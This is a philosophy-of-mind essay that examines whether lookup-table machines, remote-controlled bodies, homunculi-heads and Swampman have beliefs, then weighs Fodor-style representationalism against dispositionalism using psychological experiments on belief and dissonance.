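In a textbook on the philosophy of mind, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson use Block's example against the view that anything with the right inputs and outputs has a mind. They compare the machine to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott objects that this comparison treats the part of the machine that searches the table as though it were a person. He argues that if anything in the machine thinks, it is the whole system, and that any memories it has are of things like doing arithmetic for the judge, not of searching a table.

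Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also think the machine's later states don't depend on its earlier ones in the way ours do. What we think on Monday helps to cause the states that govern how we respond on Tuesday. But the machine's designers fixed almost everything about it in advance, and only its place in the tree changes.

Pelczar defends the machine against this objection. He imagines replacing someone's brain with a computer that has a vast collection of spreadsheets. Each row pairs one possible state of the body's sense organs with a movement and the number of the spreadsheet to open next. He points out that the spreadsheet open on Tuesday depends on which ones were open on Monday and on what the senses have registered since, so the machine's later responses do depend on its earlier states.

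Pelczar thinks the only remaining difference is that the spreadsheets contain all the possible responses beforehand. To show that this doesn't matter, he imagines a demon who, before Pelczar was born, wrote down everything his brain might do at each moment. The demon's notebook wouldn't stop him from thinking. Nor would it if the demon used the notebook to move his brain from each state to the next, much as some early modern philosophers thought God does. But in this story his brain still goes through all its usual states, and the demon replaces only what moves it from one to the next. The spreadsheets replace the brain states as well, so a critic can accept what Pelczar says about the demon and still deny that the machine thinks.

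Pelczar's positive argument is that our beliefs and desires are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour we take as evidence of them. He thinks what is primarily responsible is the way signals leaving the brain depend on signals that entered it earlier. Since the spreadsheets preserve this dependence, he concludes that they preserve beliefs and desires. He recognises that an opponent could instead identify beliefs with whatever inside the brain makes its outputs depend on its inputs. But he thinks the opponent needs a reason to do so, and he rejects the reasons others have offered.

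One of these is that thinkers must be able to reason. Suppose a woman believes that a rooster has crowed and that roosters crow only at dawn, and infers that the sun is about to rise. This is an inference, and not just a series of thoughts, because her third belief depends on the first two. Pelczar suggests that a belief may depend on others in this way if the thinker would hold it in any similar situation in which she held the others. The machine can meet this condition, because in all the relevant parts of its table, the entries that make it respond as though it held the first two beliefs also make it respond as though it held the third.

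But these responses fit together only because the entries happen to be consistent. If a programmer had mistyped one, the machine would accept both premises and deny the conclusion at that point, and its other replies would stay the same. By contrast, changing how the woman draws conclusions would affect many conversations on many subjects. Pelczar can reply that this is a difference in how the two would behave if altered, and that the unaltered machine is as consistent as she is. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether reasoning requires one thought to lead to another, or only that the right thoughts occur together.

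Cameron also accepts the machine as a thinker, since we could interpret it as having thoughts, and she argues that we should distrust the intuition that it has none. That intuition may arise because our sense that no such machine could exist affects how we react when we try to imagine it. Block agrees that intuitions about strange machines are easy to manipulate, but he says that many of his replies to objections were meant to show that our reaction to this machine comes from the extreme simplicity of its processing.

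### What the example rules out

If Block is right about the source of the intuition, and right to trust it, then a simple search through an enormous memory can't be thinking, however sensible its results. But his example doesn't show what kind of processing a thinker needs, and he doubts that all intelligent beings share a single kind.

Block also doubts that all unintelligent machines with sensible behaviour would share a kind of processing. One computer might search a table, while another might start with the position and velocity of every particle in your body, calculate how they would move, and make a robot behave accordingly. When you did philosophy, the robot would say and do just what you did, but in Block's view the computer would only be calculating the paths of particles. He thinks one could argue for this view, but he leaves out most of the argument. McDermott would probably disagree,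 since he wants to leave open the possibility that even a very detailed simulation of a brain could have beliefs.

Someone could therefore agree with Block about the lookup machine and still accept that any other system that behaves like a believer is one, whatever its design.

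## Remote-controlled bodies and bodies without a past

In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagines a human body controlled by a machine rather like Block's. The Body, as he calls it, looks normal but has no brain. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars, where Martians have stored a huge but finite list of conditionals. Each one specifies what a typical person with a certain history would do in response to a certain stimulus. If someone treads on The Body's foot, a signal goes to Mars, the computer finds the conditional that applies, and The Body winces and complains.

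Peacocke says that The Body has no beliefs or other propositional attitudes, and calls it "just a Martian marionette". Cameron doubts that there is a typical human response to many kinds of stimulus, so she has the Martians give The Body a personality of its own. Peacocke could accept this change. But his example has several odd features. The Body's controls are on another planet, other minds set them up, they work by stored conditionals, and The Body may never have come across most of the things it seems to talk about. Any of these might be why we hesitate to call it a believer.

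### Moving the computer into the skull

Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable, but he mainly asks whether it would refute interpretivism if correct. He thinks it would if the reason The Body lacked beliefs were that thinking beings controlled it. The Ideal Interpreter would then have to know whether the controllers could think, and she isn't supposed to start out with facts of that kind.

She might try to find out by interpreting the Martians. But suppose Venusians seem to control the Martians, Plutonians seem to control the Venusians, and so on. If nothing with thinking controllers counts as a believer, she can't decide whether the Martians think until she knows whether the Venusians do, and she faces the same problem with the Venusians. If she reached someone nobody controlled, she could settle that case and work back. But the interpretivist's formula has to hold for every possible believer,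 and in some possible cases the chain might go on forever or run in a circle. She would then never reach a final opinion about The Body.

Byrne escapes this regress by arguing that the Martians are a misleading detail. We can shrink the computer to the size of a brain and put it inside The Body's skull, and he thinks this should make no difference to our considered opinion about The Body's mind. He thinks the Martians' evil intentions can be left out too. If we still deny that The Body has beliefs, our reason must be how the computer works, which we can describe to the interpreter without mentioning anyone's thoughts.

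This argument leaves the verdict open. Once the computer is in the skull, some people may feel that The Body is simply a person with an unusual brain. If they agree that moving a computer can't create a mind, they should conclude that The Body had beliefs all along.

Peacocke would presumably stick to his verdict, because he doesn't object to remote control itself. According to Cameron, he discusses Dennett's story "Where Am I?", in which a brain controls its body by radio, and agrees that this brain can think. He objects that The Body and the computer together have no states related to one another in the way we ordinarily take beliefs, experiences, memories and intentions to be.

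In a reply that Cameron quotes, Dennett concentrates on where the controls are and how many bodies they control. If the Martian computer controls only The Body, he thinks we were right to attribute beliefs to the person we met, who just keeps his brain in an unusual place. He thinks the same if the computer houses a separate controller for each of several bodies. But if one program coordinates them all, he thinks the program is the real believer. If two of its bodies argued in a café as part of a single plan, they would be like two puppets worked by one puppeteer. Their apparent opinions would be part of the program's performance, and they would have none of their own.

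Dennett can say this without treating mechanism as important in itself, since we would presumably predict the two bodies better from the plan than from each body's apparent beliefs. But as Cameron points out, Dennett doesn't address Peacocke's complaint about how the computer produces The Body's behaviour.

### Small agents in the head

Shrinking the computer seems to leave The Body's mind as it was, but the result is less clear if someone is controlling The Body. Suppose a Martian listens to everything people say to The Body and decides how it should answer. If we shrink her and put her in its skull, there is certainly a thinker in there, but it is tempting to say that she is the only one and that The Body is her vehicle. A dispositionalist could partly explain this temptation by pointing out that the Martian might get tired of the act, and The Body would then stop behaving like the person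 it seemed to be.

This explanation doesn't apply to what Block calls homunculi-heads. A homunculi-head looks and acts like a person, but a network of tiny agents operates it by imitating a person's functional organisation. Its inner states therefore have the same causal roles as our mental states. For example, when its eyes register rain, one agent might press a button that alerts a second. If a third has already signalled the state that corresponds to wanting to stay dry, the second makes the hand reach for an umbrella. None of the agents needs to know that it is raining.

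Block says one can argue that a homunculi-head has no mind because there are agents inside it. This is a problem for functionalists, because a homunculi-head has the causal organisation they think is enough for a mind. Block reports that they often reply by imagining that a best friend and valued colleague turned out to be a homunculi-head. They say they would still regard the friend as intelligent, because inner differences don't matter if they don't affect what someone does or would do.

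If Block is right about the lookup machine, such differences can matter, and the reply fails. But functionalists don't need that reply. They can say that their colleague thinks because his inner states have the right causal roles, and that the lookup machine doesn't think because its states lack them. So Block's argument against behaviourism gives them no reason to change their minds about homunculi-heads.

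Block imagines a robot whose computer uses a description of a particular woman's psychology to work out how she would behave. He then replaces the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and follows a manual in Chinese that describes how the woman's mind works. The tiny person may know nothing about what is happening outside the robot. Block concludes that the robot seems to simulate the woman's thinking without having her thoughts.

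Cameron replies that we are interpreting the robot, not the tiny person inside it. If the robot thinks about the weather, we have no reason to expect the person inside its head to think about the weather too. Many philosophers have given a similar reply to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering questions in Chinese. They say the man merely helps a larger system to think.

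She also points out that Block rejects Searle's argument. Block judges a homunculi-head of this kind unintelligent because, he says, its states are not causally related the way our mental states are. But those relations would be the same whether a tiny person or a computer chip carried out the steps, so the tiny person shouldn't affect the judgment. He may only make the robot's lack of understanding easier to imagine.

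### A man made by lightning

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson describes a being with an ordinary brain that nobody controls remotely. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. This replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

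Davidson nevertheless denies that Swampman recognises the friends, because Swampman has never met them. He also denies that Swampman can remember the house. Swampman doesn't mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he didn't learn the sound in circumstances that would give it that meaning or any other. Davidson concludes that Swampman doesn't mean anything by the sounds he makes, and has no thoughts.

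He offers the example as an alternative to Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where a different liquid looks and behaves just like water. Two physically identical women, one on each planet, say "Here's a glass of water." They mean different things because one learned the word from water and the other from the lookalike, which Davidson calls "twater". So what people believe depends partly on what they have dealt with in the past. In a passage quoted in *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, he says that physically similar people can differ in their thoughts just as they can differ in whether they are sunburned. A lamp might leave someone's skin in exactly the same condition as the sun would, but the result wouldn't be sunburn.

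Twin Earth shows at most that the past helps to determine what someone believes. Both women have beliefs, and the question is whether these are about water or twater. Davidson goes further and claims that someone without a past believes nothing, because he thinks that nothing has yet given Swampman's words any meaning. Cameron suspects instead that Swampman is a thinker as soon as he starts acting like Davidson, though she doesn't argue for this.

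She also says she has found nothing explicit in Davidson about whether Swampman could become a thinker later. But in a footnote to the example, Davidson denies that accidental or artificial beings can't think, and says that Swampman only needs time to acquire a suitable causal history. If he looks at the house every day for a year, he can presumably come to have beliefs about it. Davidson doesn't say how long this would take. At some point Swampman would start to believe things, although this might not change his behaviour or how his brain worked.

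### Why Davidson's verdict is awkward

If Swampman says "Here comes the postman" whenever the postman approaches, the radical interpreter will interpret him as she would have interpreted Davidson. She doesn't need to know how he came to use the words. *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* reports that Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig see a tension between radical interpretation, which relies on a speaker's present dispositions and surroundings, and Davidson's verdict that Swampman has no thoughts because he lacks the right past.

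We could tell the interpreter about the lightning without revealing anyone's thoughts, but we would have to explain why it should change her mind, since she can apply the principle of charity to Swampman as successfully as to anyone else. Lepore and Ludwig argue that the demand for a past must have some other basis, because it has nothing to do with the patterns of attitudes that someone needs to act for reasons. Adding this demand would also partly undermine Davidson's view that the interpreter's standpoint is basic. They would keep radical interpretation and give up Davidson's verdict that Swampman has no thoughts.

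Nor does the verdict help those who think inner mechanism matters. Swampman has a normal human brain that works normally. If the right inner organisation were enough for belief, he would have beliefs, just as he would if the right dispositions were enough. Schroeder, in *Monsters Among Us*, compares such beings to the philosopher's zombie, which is physically just like a person but isn't conscious. Swampman might have all the conscious experiences a zombie lacks, and if so, he would also be a believer on Schwitzgebel's account.

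Like Davidson, Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander think that history matters. They have defended teleosemantic theories, on which, roughly, what an inner state is about depends on what evolution or learning has selected it to do. The blog post *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists these theories among those challenged by the intuition that Swampman's states are about things. It expresses this intuition by adapting Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice*. Swampman eats the same food as we do, suffers from the same diseases and laughs if you tickle him. But defenders of history can accept all of this and still deny that his states are about anything, just as a burn from a lamp can hurt as much as sunburn without being sunburn.

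*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* rejects the example itself. It argues that people could tell the two apart, because Davidson dies in one part of the swamp and Swampman appears in another, with no experience of having got there. It adds that Swampman might even be insane from the start. This seems too pessimistic. People who fall asleep in a car and wake up somewhere else are confused for a moment and then recover, and Swampman's brain is just like Davidson's.

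### Changing one thing at a time

Peacocke's example changes several things at once, so it can't show which of them matters. We can separate them by starting with an ordinary woman and changing one thing about her at a time, while her behaviour stays the same. Each column of the table shows the result of a different test for being a believer, and "yes" means she passes.

| What we change | She is interpretable (Cameron) | No other thinkers operate her | Her inner states are related as beliefs, memories and intentions are (Peacocke) | She has a history of dealing with the world (Davidson) |
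|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her brain is on Mars and controls her by radio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tiny agents do her brain's work, with the same causal organisation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A computer in her skull has controlled her since birth, using stored conditionals | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lightning made her a moment ago, with a normal brain | Yes | Yes | Probably | Not yet |

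Moving the brain changes none of the verdicts. The tiny agents make a difference only if the involvement of other thinkers matters in itself, and that condition led to Byrne's regress. The last row includes "probably" because the woman made by lightning has no real memories, only states that will affect her later thoughts and actions as memories would. Someone who applied Peacocke's test strictly might count the lack of real memories against her.

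The last two rows matter to ascriptivists who want to deny that The Body has beliefs. They would rather not appeal to its mechanism, but they could appeal to its past, which an interpreter can discover without looking inside it. The philosopher William Child sketches a reply of this kind to Block's machine, and Cameron extends it to The Body. The Martians might have written their conditionals from their knowledge of human physiology, without ever having seen a teapot. If The Body hasn't seen one either, nothing connects its remarks about teapots with actual teapots.

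Cameron objects that we can give The Body a normal past. Suppose the Martians take control at birth. The Body crawls about, bumps into furniture, learns its first words and goes to school, and the computer directs every movement by finding the right conditional. By the time The Body talks about teapots, it has handled hundreds of them. Its past is no longer a reason to deny that it has beliefs, so an ascriptivist must either concede that internal mechanism matters or accept that The Body has beliefs.

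### Accepting the puppet

Byrne describes a modest version of interpretivism that avoids this choice. It concerns only whether something thinks at all:

*x* is a thinking being if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter, were there one, would be disposed to judge that *x* is a thinking being.

Byrne doubts that this thesis has any convincing counterexamples. The Body isn't one, because the interpreter can take its computer into account. But we can't work out from the thesis what she should conclude. Byrne also suspects that people find the thesis appealing merely because other human beings seem such obvious examples of thinkers.

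Cameron takes the bolder view that The Body is a thinker, even with its computer on Mars, because we could interpret it as having thoughts. She also accepts the lookup machine as a thinker. She argues that Peacocke may be confusing what The Body thinks with what happens in the machinery that enables it to think. People aren't aware of most of what their brains do, and nobody expects each step to be a belief or an intention. The Body wouldn't be aware of searching through conditionals either. To it, ideas would sometimes seem to follow from earlier ones and sometimes to appear from nowhere, much as ours do.

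She also distrusts our first reactions to unfamiliar minds, because people have often denied mental capacities to members of other races. If we spent years with The Body, and it made us laugh, helped us with our plans and knew just what to say to make us furious, we might stop doubting that it had thoughts.

We might indeed come to think that The Body has beliefs, but that wouldn't show that we were right. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy to talk to a program that only looked for key words. Cameron could answer that The Body, unlike that program, would keep responding as a believer would, however long we knew it and whatever we asked. If belief depends only on what a thing would do, that is a good reason to trust our judgement. Peacocke denies that it does, so he has no reason to concede.

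Cameron leaves part of his complaint unanswered, because she sets aside the question of how beliefs cause behaviour. When a woman takes an umbrella because she thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry, the belief and the desire seem to contribute separately to what she does. The same belief might later lead her to bring in the washing. When The Body takes an umbrella, the computer finds a single conditional that covers The Body's whole history and current sensory input. A different conditional makes it bring in the washing. Cameron suggests that beliefs and desires might exist at a higher level than the computer's own states, and points out that neither Peacocke nor Block has shown that they can't. But she doesn't explain how one belief could help cause both actions.

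## Beliefs as inner states that cause behaviour

Representationalists have a simple explanation of how one belief can lead a woman both to take an umbrella and to bring in the washing. On this view, her belief is an inner state that represents that it is raining and helps to cause both actions.

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of this view. He writes that having a propositional attitude is "being in some computational relation to an internal representation" (quoted in Klempner 1997, *A Defense of Intentional Realism*). The representation is a sentence in an inner code that philosophers call Mentalese. Some part of the brain realises the sentence, much as ink on a page realises a sentence of English. Klempner points out that if Fodor is right, someone with a suitable brain scanner and enough knowledge of psychology could point at the image and truthfully say, "That's his belief that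 snow is white."

The computational relation is how the mind uses the sentence. Suppose a walker and a farmer each have an inner sentence that means that it is raining. If the walker's mind treats it as information about the weather, so that it helps make her open an umbrella, then she believes that it is raining. If the farmer's mind treats it as a goal, so that he is pleased when clouds gather, then he wants it to rain. Philosophers often say that the walker has the sentence in her "belief box" and the farmer has it in his "desire box". The metaphor only separates what a sentence means from how the mind uses it, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, warn that the boxes are not places in the mind. Separating meaning from use would explain why people can believe, doubt, hope or fear the same thing.

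### One inference, step by step

Suppose Ana believes that all tigers are striped. At the zoo she reads that an animal called Raja, which is asleep out of sight, is a tiger, and she concludes that Raja is striped. On Fodor's theory, she starts with two inner sentences:

1. ALL TIGERS ARE STRIPED
2. RAJA IS A TIGER

Her mind also follows a rule. Whenever it has one sentence of the form ALL Fs ARE G and another of the form *a* IS AN F, it may add the sentence *a* IS G. Here the rule produces a third sentence:

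3. RAJA IS STRIPED

The rule applies because the symbol TIGER occurs in both of the first two sentences. A machine could check for this match without understanding anything about tigers. But the rule never leads from true sentences to a false one, so a process that responds only to the form of the sentences still produces sensible thoughts.

Ana can reuse the same parts. If she also has the sentence ALL TIGERS ARE DANGEROUS, then RAJA IS A TIGER will lead her to keep her hand out of the cage. One belief can therefore contribute to many conclusions and actions, depending on which other beliefs it combines with. By contrast, the computer that controls Peacocke's Body needs a separate conditional for each situation.

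Fodor also used structured sentences to explain what he called the systematicity of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor's explanation, the only one he said he knew of, was that people build thoughts out of reusable parts. If they instead acquired thoughts one by one, like a tourist memorising phrases from a phrase book, it would be surprising that the two abilities go together.

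Klempner thinks systematicity is also compatible with a dispositional view. An ascriptivist could point out that we would hesitate to say that someone believes John loves Mary if she couldn't understand the idea that Mary loves John. We might doubt that she could tell who loves whom. So some of the systematicity may come from our standards for ascribing beliefs. But unlike Fodor's theory, this doesn't explain how human beings come to meet those standards so reliably.

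Some experimental evidence suggests that people reason by using the form of sentences. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a 2012 study by Reverberi and colleagues in which people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". Being shown a "3" that they didn't consciously see then made them quicker to respond to an "8", but an "8" didn't make them quicker to respond to a "3". If people had merely associated the two numbers, we might expect the effect to work in both directions. The result suggests that they unconsciously used the conditional as a rule. But the study tested conditionals that people had just read, and it doesn't show that all their beliefs are inner sentences.

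### Identifying beliefs by psychological laws

Fodor's definition leaves open exactly how the mind has to use a sentence for it to be a belief. Many functionalists looked for the answer in common-sense principles, such as the principle that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are psychofunctionalists, who think science has to discover the answer. On their view, an inner sentence is a belief if it obeys the psychological laws that describe how people acquire, store and change their beliefs.

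Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, compare this with the discovery of gold's atomic structure, which supposedly allowed people to tell gold from pyrite. Scientists might similarly find an inner state that resembles what people ordinarily call belief, though not necessarily perfectly. If they find nothing close enough, belief will have no more place in science than phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

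This approach gives Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum a reply to some of Schwitzgebel's favourite cases. He asks whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 127, and suggests that the question has no clear answer. They think it has one, because either she has stored a sentence with that content or she would have to work it out. Working it out should usually take longer than recalling it. They admit that response times can mislead. Someone may need longer to recall an old stored password than to judge that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush.

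Geraldine denies that her son smokes marijuana but is suspicious when he comes home late. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, she has stored two contradictory beliefs in separate fragments of memory, one of which guides what she says over lunch and the other what she does at night. David Lewis described a milder case from his own life. He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Philosophers who reject inner sentences also talk of fragmented beliefs, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that only stored representations explain what the fragments are.

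Schwitzgebel might answer that this raises a harder question, which is how to say which representations cause a piece of behaviour. He calls this the Problem of Causal Specification, and it is one of his objections to representationalism. When a woman takes an umbrella, she might be using a mental sentence that means that it is raining, that the pavement is wet, or that she will get soaked without it. We would ascribe all three beliefs to her. A representationalist has to suppose that some of them caused her to take the umbrella and others perhaps didn't, although we may have no idea which.

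### Believing what one reads

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose, among other laws, that people acquire beliefs automatically. On this view, which psychologists associate with Spinoza, people accept a statement as they understand it and need further effort to reject it. Descartes held instead that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it. If the Spinozan view is right, distracting people should make them believe more falsehoods.

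Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested this in 1990 by telling students they would learn some Hopi words. The students read statements such as "A monishna is a star", and after most of them a screen showed whether the statement was true or false. Sometimes a tone sounded just afterwards, and the students had to press a button. When nothing had interrupted them, they later misremembered 21 per cent of the false statements as true. The interruption raised this to 33 per cent but did not make them misremember more of the true statements as false.

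In a second study, published in 1993, participants read crime reports in which red text marked false details. These details made the crime seem worse in some participants' reports and less serious in others'. Participants who also had to search for digits on the screen recommended about eleven years in prison in the first case and about six in the second. Without the distraction, the difference was only about a year. Porot and Mandelbaum take this to show that the distracted readers believed the false details, since they used them as premises.

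Later experiments suggest that the law is at best too simple. In 2005, Uri Hasson and his colleagues found that distraction did not have this effect when it was informative to learn that a statement was false. In 2022, Marion Vorms and her colleagues repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible statements. Interrupted participants showed no bias towards "true" for the implausible statements, and tended to remember them as false. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people accept every statement before they assess it.

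### Changing one's mind to feel better

Another proposed law comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when they encounter information that conflicts with what they believe, and try to relieve the discomfort in whatever way is easiest. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the theory explains why Geraldine is so critical of a friend whose child smokes marijuana. The topic activates both of her contradictory beliefs, and she relieves the discomfort by condemning her friend.

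In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a little at a time. They then asked some of the students to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun, and paid them either one dollar or twenty. Finally, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Each group had twenty students.

| Group | Average rating |
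|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 |

The students who received one dollar gave higher ratings than those who received twenty, which is the opposite of what we would expect if rewards simply made people like what they were rewarded for. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the result by supposing that nearly everyone believes they are a good person. Twenty dollars was a lot of money in 1959, so it gave the students who received it an excuse for lying. The students who received one dollar had no such excuse, and could keep thinking well of themselves only by coming to believe the tasks had been fun.

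In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a much larger test of the same idea, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Two groups wrote essays arguing for something they disagreed with, but only one group felt free to refuse. According to the theory, that group should have changed their attitudes more, because they couldn't blame anyone else for what they had written. The two groups' attitudes did not differ significantly. Both groups' attitudes did differ from those of people who had written a neutral essay, but they might just have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

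Other evidence for dissonance comes from experiments on choice. Someone ranks twelve albums, and the experimenter offers him his choice of two that he ranked almost equally. When he ranks the albums again, the one he chose tends to move up and the other down. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that people with amnesia show the same effect although they can't form new conscious memories, which suggests that the process is unconscious.

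In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out a flaw in the usual design of these experiments. A ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes. If a person slightly preferred one album all along, he would probably choose it and also rank it higher the second time, so the change in his rankings wouldn't show that his attitude had changed. In 2021, Michal Enisman and colleagues combined the results of experiments that avoid this flaw and still found that choosing changed people's preferences. This evidence has therefore held up better than the evidence from the experiments on lying and essay writing.

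These results are a problem for psychofunctionalists in particular. Fodor's theory doesn't depend on any of these laws, because people could think in inner sentences without feeling dissonance. But if the laws define the role that makes a sentence a belief, and several of them are doubtful, psychofunctionalists don't yet know what that role is. Schwitzgebel's complaint that representationalists rely on a cartoon sketch of the mind still has some force.

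Even well-established laws wouldn't refute dispositionalism by themselves. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask how a disposition could grow stronger over time without being exercised, as beliefs sometimes seem to. But a rubber band becomes more brittle as it ages in a drawer, even though nobody stretches it. A dispositionalist can accept that people's dispositions change in surprising ways and that psychologists should look inside people for the causes.

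### Acting because of what one believes

The argument from causal explanation doesn't depend on particular experiments. We can state it like this:

1. People often act because of what they believe.
2. In explanations of this kind, "because" cites a cause.
3. Beliefs can cause actions only if they are inner states.
4. So beliefs are inner states.

Davidson gave an influential argument for the second premise. In a version that Klempner uses, a man sets out for the west because he wants to get rich and believes there is gold in the hills. Suppose he also wants to escape his creditors and believes they won't follow him. He has two good reasons to go, but he might have acted on only one. Davidson argued that the reason he acted on must be the one that caused him to go.

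A dispositionalist could instead ask what the man would have done in other circumstances. If he would have stayed at home had there been no gold, then he went for the gold. This works in many cases, but not if either reason alone would have been enough to make him go. He would then have gone even without the gold, and even without the debts, so we can't tell from either fact which reason he acted on. A representationalist can say that it depends on which inner states actually started him packing. The dispositionalist has to find the answer elsewhere, perhaps in what the man was thinking at the time, or accept that there is no answer.

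Even if Davidson is right that beliefs cause actions, it doesn't follow that they are sentences in the head, as Fodor held. Davidson himself thought reasons were causes, but he explained belief through interpretation. Klempner also accepts that beliefs cause actions but rejects Fodor's theory, and thinks beliefs are highly complex dispositions to behave in certain ways.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions can't play this causal role. A glass doesn't break just because it is fragile, since something also has to hit it. The dispositionalist might reply that the real cause is the disposition's underlying basis, but then she has to say what that basis is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum doubt that it could be a kind of brain state, because nobody has matched each belief to a single kind. If it is a mental representation, she has conceded most of what the representationalist wanted.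 And if she denies that beliefs are causes at all, she can't explain inference, in which some beliefs cause others.

One reply is that "because" can introduce a disposition even if the disposition doesn't set events in motion. "The glass broke because it was fragile" is a good explanation of why this glass broke and the one beside it didn't. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept something like this for personality traits. They say that knowing someone is conscientious helps us understand why he has no credit-card debt, although his conscientiousness isn't a particular thing inside him that interacts with other things to produce his behaviour. The question is then whether beliefs explain actions in the same way. Schwitzgebel, who compares belief with extraversion, will probably say that they do.

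"Because" can also introduce facts that aren't causes, as in "Two brothers can't divide seven marbles equally because seven is an odd number." Similarly, when we say that the man went west because he believed there was gold there, we might be showing why the journey made sense to him rather than naming its cause. But anyone who gives this reply needs some other way to pick out the reason the man acted on, which was the difficulty Davidson raised.

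The dispositionalist can answer the point about inference with Schwitzgebel's distinction between what causes a trait and what the trait consists in. Inner sentences might cause Ana to have the dispositions of someone who believes that Raja is striped, while her belief consists in having those dispositions.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this compromise. They think we should decide what belief is by looking at what appears in the best explanations of the facts about belief. On their view, if inner sentences explain why one belief leads to another, those sentences are the beliefs. This principle works well for gold, but not for everything. The best explanation of why someone is the fastest runner in her school may mention her muscles, but being the fastest runner isn't a matter of having muscles of a certain kind. Representationalists therefore need to show that belief is more like gold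 than like being the fastest runner, and they can't do that just by showing that something inside people explains their beliefs.

### What ordinary speakers have in mind

One way to decide whether belief is like gold is to ask what people mean when they talk about beliefs. If they mean inner causes, a philosopher who says beliefs are patterns of dispositions may be talking about something else.

According to Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, Posłajko argues that ordinary people treat beliefs as inner states that are "concrete causes of behaviour", although he himself denies that beliefs are real in this sense. People say things like "She quit smoking because she believed it was hurting her health." Posłajko sees no important difference between this use of causal language and its use elsewhere.

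In his doctoral dissertation, *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, Curry (2018) calls the idea that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes "Davidson's dogma". He argues that psychologists who study how people understand one another have assumed this idea rather than found evidence for it. On his view, when we mention the smoker's belief, we give her reason for quitting and describe what she is like, without speculating about the mechanism that made her throw away her cigarettes.

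Komorowska-Mach disagrees with both. She thinks people do assume that something inside the smoker caused her to quit, but don't assume it was a separate object called a belief. She compares belief with wind. Someone who says she has a headache because it is windy means that something real caused the headache, not merely that she felt gusts on her cheek. But she doesn't suppose that a thing called windiness acts on her head. People also never ask exactly how many beliefs someone has about a subject, as we might expect if they thought of beliefs as separate objects.

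She suggests that people first understand one another more holistically, and divide up what they understand only when they have to put it into words. Babies notice which object someone is trying to reach before there is any evidence that they think about separate beliefs and desires. Some communities reportedly have no words for belief or desire, yet their members understand one another well.

This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't settle what adults mean by "believe". People might acquire the idea of separate inner causes when they learn to talk about beliefs, even if babies lack it. Komorowska-Mach presents her account only as a plausible alternative that shifts the burden of proof. She also doubts that ordinary surveys could settle the question, because they might lead people to adopt a philosophical theory they didn't already hold.

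Her view gives less support than it might seem to the idea that inner workings are irrelevant. If people assume that believers have real inner causes of some kind, something with the right outward behaviour but the wrong sort of interior might not be what they mean by a believer. Even if Curry is right about ordinary speakers, there might still be inner states that deserve the name "belief" in psychology.

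### Curry's comparison with colour

Curry accepts this last possibility. In an article also called *How Beliefs are like Colors* (2021), he distinguishes the beliefs that people ascribe to one another, which he calls attitudes, from the inner states that cognitive scientists may call beliefs. He thinks both may exist, but that it is a mistake to treat them as the same thing.

Curry compares this with a problem about colour. Every surface reflects a certain percentage of the light at each wavelength, and some philosophers identify its colour with this pattern of reflection. But two surfaces with different patterns can look the same colour, and one surface can look different to different people. A photograph of a striped dress became famous in the 2010s because about 60 per cent of people saw the dress as white and gold and about 30 per cent saw it as blue and black. Curry concludes that the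 colours we see depend partly on who is looking. Physicists can still study patterns of reflection and call them colours.

Curry argues that beliefs and inner states can fail to match in the same two ways. He describes three people in a café to show that people can share a belief without sharing an inner state. Mo, the barista, pours a coffee for Delia, who warns her three-year-old son, Roger, that it is very hot. All three believe that there is hot coffee in the mug. But Mo represents it as a French roast made from Guatemalan beans, at 196°F, in a mug by a local potter. Delia represents it as a dark roast that she remembers liking. Roger thinks that any drinking vessel is a mug and doesn't know that there are different kinds of coffee, so he may conclude that every cup in the café is full of something dangerous. Their inner representations have different contents and lead to different conclusions,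 and Curry sees no good reason to say that any one of them is the real belief that there is hot coffee in the mug.

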